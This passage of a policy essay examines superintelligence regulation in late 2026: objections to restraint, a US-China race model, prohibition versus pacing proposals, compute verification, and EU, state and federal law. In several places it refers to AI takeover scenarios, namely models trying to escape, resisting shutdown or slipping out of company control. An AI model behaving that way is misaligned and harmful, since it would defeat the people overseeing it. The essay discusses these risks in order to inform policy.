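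The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to risk an operation, but a handful of companies would decide for everyone whether to risk building superintelligence. People's interests also differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. Someone who is old or seriously ill has more to gain from haste than a healthy child.

Waiting might expose people to other dangers that superintelligence could remove. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This difference is a reason not to leave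 the decision to developers, even if the gamble is worth taking at some point.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

A common objection is that speculative dangers take attention away from real ones. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) offers an unusual version. It argues that software far below superintelligence will help people engineer diseases, and that a single capable fanatic could make superintelligence irrelevant to humanity's future. It concludes that efforts to counter superintelligence would be dangerous if they diverted people from that threat.

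The paper is right that a narrow system could cause a catastrophe first. But the dangers from narrow systems and from superintelligence now come partly from the same models, so a company that tests a model for help with biological weapons can also test it for attempts to escape. Incident reports and better security help with both dangers. The paper's objection is stronger against a ban that covers only superintelligence, because such a ban would do little about fraud or job losses.

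American politics in late 2026 shows little sign that superintelligence is crowding out other concerns. If anything, present harms are taking priority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives children's online safety and chip export controls the best chance of becoming law.

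### Whether rules favour large companies and powerful states

Large companies can afford regulation more easily than small ones. If a safety law cost each developer $20 million a year, it could bankrupt a start-up with 30 employees, whereas Anthropic spent that much on computing about every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers, which is reasonable while only rich companies can build the most capable models. But as training gets cheaper, a small company could build something dangerous. The law would then have to cover small developers too or leave a growing number of potentially dangerous models unregulated.

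Giving the state more power is a more serious concern. An official who can stop a training run in an emergency could also use that power against a company that annoyed the president. A ban with an exemption for national security could leave the most capable systems with the armed forces, which would make a coup with obedient AI easier. Time limits, published reasons and quick court review would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it.

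In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This seems sensible for risks that appear gradually, but it is harder to defend if the first clear evidence of danger could be a disaster.

### Whether rivals would carry on

The Trump administration and others argue that if the United States restrains its companies, China will get ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has three dangers of its own.

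The first is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and even the winner's lead could be brief if spies stole its methods.

The second danger is war. Countries in a race have a reason to automate military decisions, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. They also can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, its rival might attack first. But Rendall and colleagues note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

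The third is that people lose control of the AI and nobody wins. A race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together. It also lets the least careful developer decide for everyone whether a system is safe. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

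Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make the world safer, because the United States could use part of it to slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. The pauses of 2026 support him slightly, since companies did give up several weeks, but a lead of a few months leaves little time for slowing down.

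Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little sign of that goal in China's public statements or behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says American actors have promoted the story of a race almost entirely by themselves. These points are a good reason not to treat the race as a fact, but public behaviour is weak evidence of what a secretive government does in private. China could also start racing because it believed the United States already was.

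A simple model shows when restraint can last. Suppose two rival countries each value their own victory at 100 and a loss of human control at 0. The chance that people lose control is 30% if either country races and 5% if both hold back. If people keep control, the countries are equally likely to win when both race or both hold back, but a country that races alone wins 90% of the time. The results depend on how bad each country thinks its rival's victory would be.

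| What happens | Expected value if a rival's victory is worth 20 | Expected value if it is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 57 | 76 |
| The country races alone | 64 | 67 |
| Its rival races alone | 20 | 45 |
| Both race | 42 | 56 |

In the middle column, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. In the last column, the country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, and reliable inspections might be enough. It is therefore much easier to bring leaders into an agreement if they fear a loss of control more than they fear each other.

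Even without an agreement, countries have a reason to share methods that keep AI obedient, because none of them benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What each policy tries to stop

The main proposals act on different links in the chain from today's AI to takeover.

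| Position | Supporters | What it acts on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The October 2025 statement, Miotti, MIRI | The decision to build superintelligence | A workable definition, and inspections that both the United States and China accept |
| Pacing | Amodei, the July 2026 statement on slowing AI, Christiano | Rivalry, and the speed of self-improvement | A trusted measure of progress, and rivals that slow down too |
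| Audits and disclosure | Several bills in Congress | Misaligned systems and weak security | Independent experts with full access, and someone who can act on their findings |
| Limits on compute | MIRI, Aguirre | Advanced chips | A record of where the chips are and what they do |
| Resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | The step from capability to power | Defenders who improve at least as fast as attackers |
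| No binding rules | The Trump administration | None of them directly | Companies that restrain themselves, or a danger that turns out to be small |

**Prohibition** would remove the danger most directly if it worked. The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, sets out a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4.

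A ban also has to define what it forbids. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria in the Sanders and Casar bill include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and resist being shut down. AI agents had already done the first two by the summer of 2026. The bill would cover models that companies already sell if meeting any one criterion is enough, but it might miss a dangerous system if all of them are required.

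**Pacing** would let development continue at a speed that safety work can match. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace across the industry, and finally cooperating internationally. Competitors that agree to delay their products could break competition law, so they would probably need government permission. They would also need a measure of progress they trust, and METR's heavily redacted work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to give outsiders such a measure.

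Audits and disclosure slow development less, but they don't by themselves make a system safe. An auditor who finds a serious problem needs a regulator with the power to intervene. Regulators also need skilled staff. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how staffing changes have affected the government's AI testing centre, originally called the US AI Safety Institute.

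**Resilience** means preparing for capable models to spread and limiting the damage they do. Its measures include repairing software faster, protecting hospitals and power grids, and reporting accidents so that others can learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on who has powerful AI are hard to enforce and concentrate it in a few hands. Their measures would be useful under any of the other policies, but would be enough by themselves only if no system ever becomes able to defeat well-prepared defenders, which their critics dispute.

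### How anyone could check

A limit on compute is easier to check than a limit on intelligence, because inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power use. MIRI's draft treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the treaty's training limit, so a hidden cluster of that size could not easily exceed it.

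Better algorithms would soon undermine this. If the computing power needed for training keeps falling fourfold each year, in five years the same 16 chips could finish equivalent training in about two days. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. Such research is much harder to check than a data centre, and restricting it would limit what scientists may study and publish.

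Even finding the chips is difficult. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries until November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close that loophole. Nvidia also announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are.

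A server can check a chip's rough location by sending a request that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The check can't show whether the chip is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. To find that out, inspectors would need access to records of the chip's work, which companies and armed forces would be reluctant to give.

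### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

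These are substantial powers to act on dangerous models, but they apply mainly to models on the European market. A company could largely avoid them by using a new model only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which partly fills the gap left by the European rules. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spends on computing in about 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law therefore relies more on publicity than on punishment. It does not give the state power to stop a training run.

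New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed legislation. National Law Review expects the laws of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas to remain the baseline for companies.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An executive order from June likewise directs officials to develop a voluntary framework with the leading developers, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026).

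### What the November elections changed

The elections gave Democrats control of Congress, but not enough seats to enact most bills alone. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Trump has opposed binding safety rules, so a strict bill would probably have to be part of a larger bill that he wants to sign.

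Federal rules are now much less likely to replace state ones. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal from June to override state AI laws for three years. Since the election, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, which could lose the bill votes it needs.

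The FRONTIER Act matters most for the danger of takeover because it covers what companies do before they release a model. The version that Crowell & Moring describe would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Either measure would work only if someone recognised the danger in time and the system had not already escaped the company's control.

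Congress can investigate without the president's approval. National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Once the new Congress meets in January, its committees can also subpoena documents and testimony. This could supply evidence that outsiders now lack, especially about internal models.

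The administration also has its own tools, including a Justice Department task force on AI litigation that can challenge state laws in court, according to Jones Walker. The states may still move faster than Congress, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the US calls the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and China calls them a dialogue on AI. Both governments mean the technology in general, so neither announcement commits them to limiting superintelligence in the strict sense.

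US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be modest but useful, because each side could learn what the other considers dangerous without giving up its lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of it. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions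 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement is broader than the one their countries reached on nuclear weapons in 2024.

None of these commitments limits how capable either country's AI may become, and neither government has announced inspections. An incident channel could stop either government from mistaking a rogue agent's attack for an act of war. It would do much less to prevent the race that Rendall and colleagues fear, because each country would still have to guess what the other was building.
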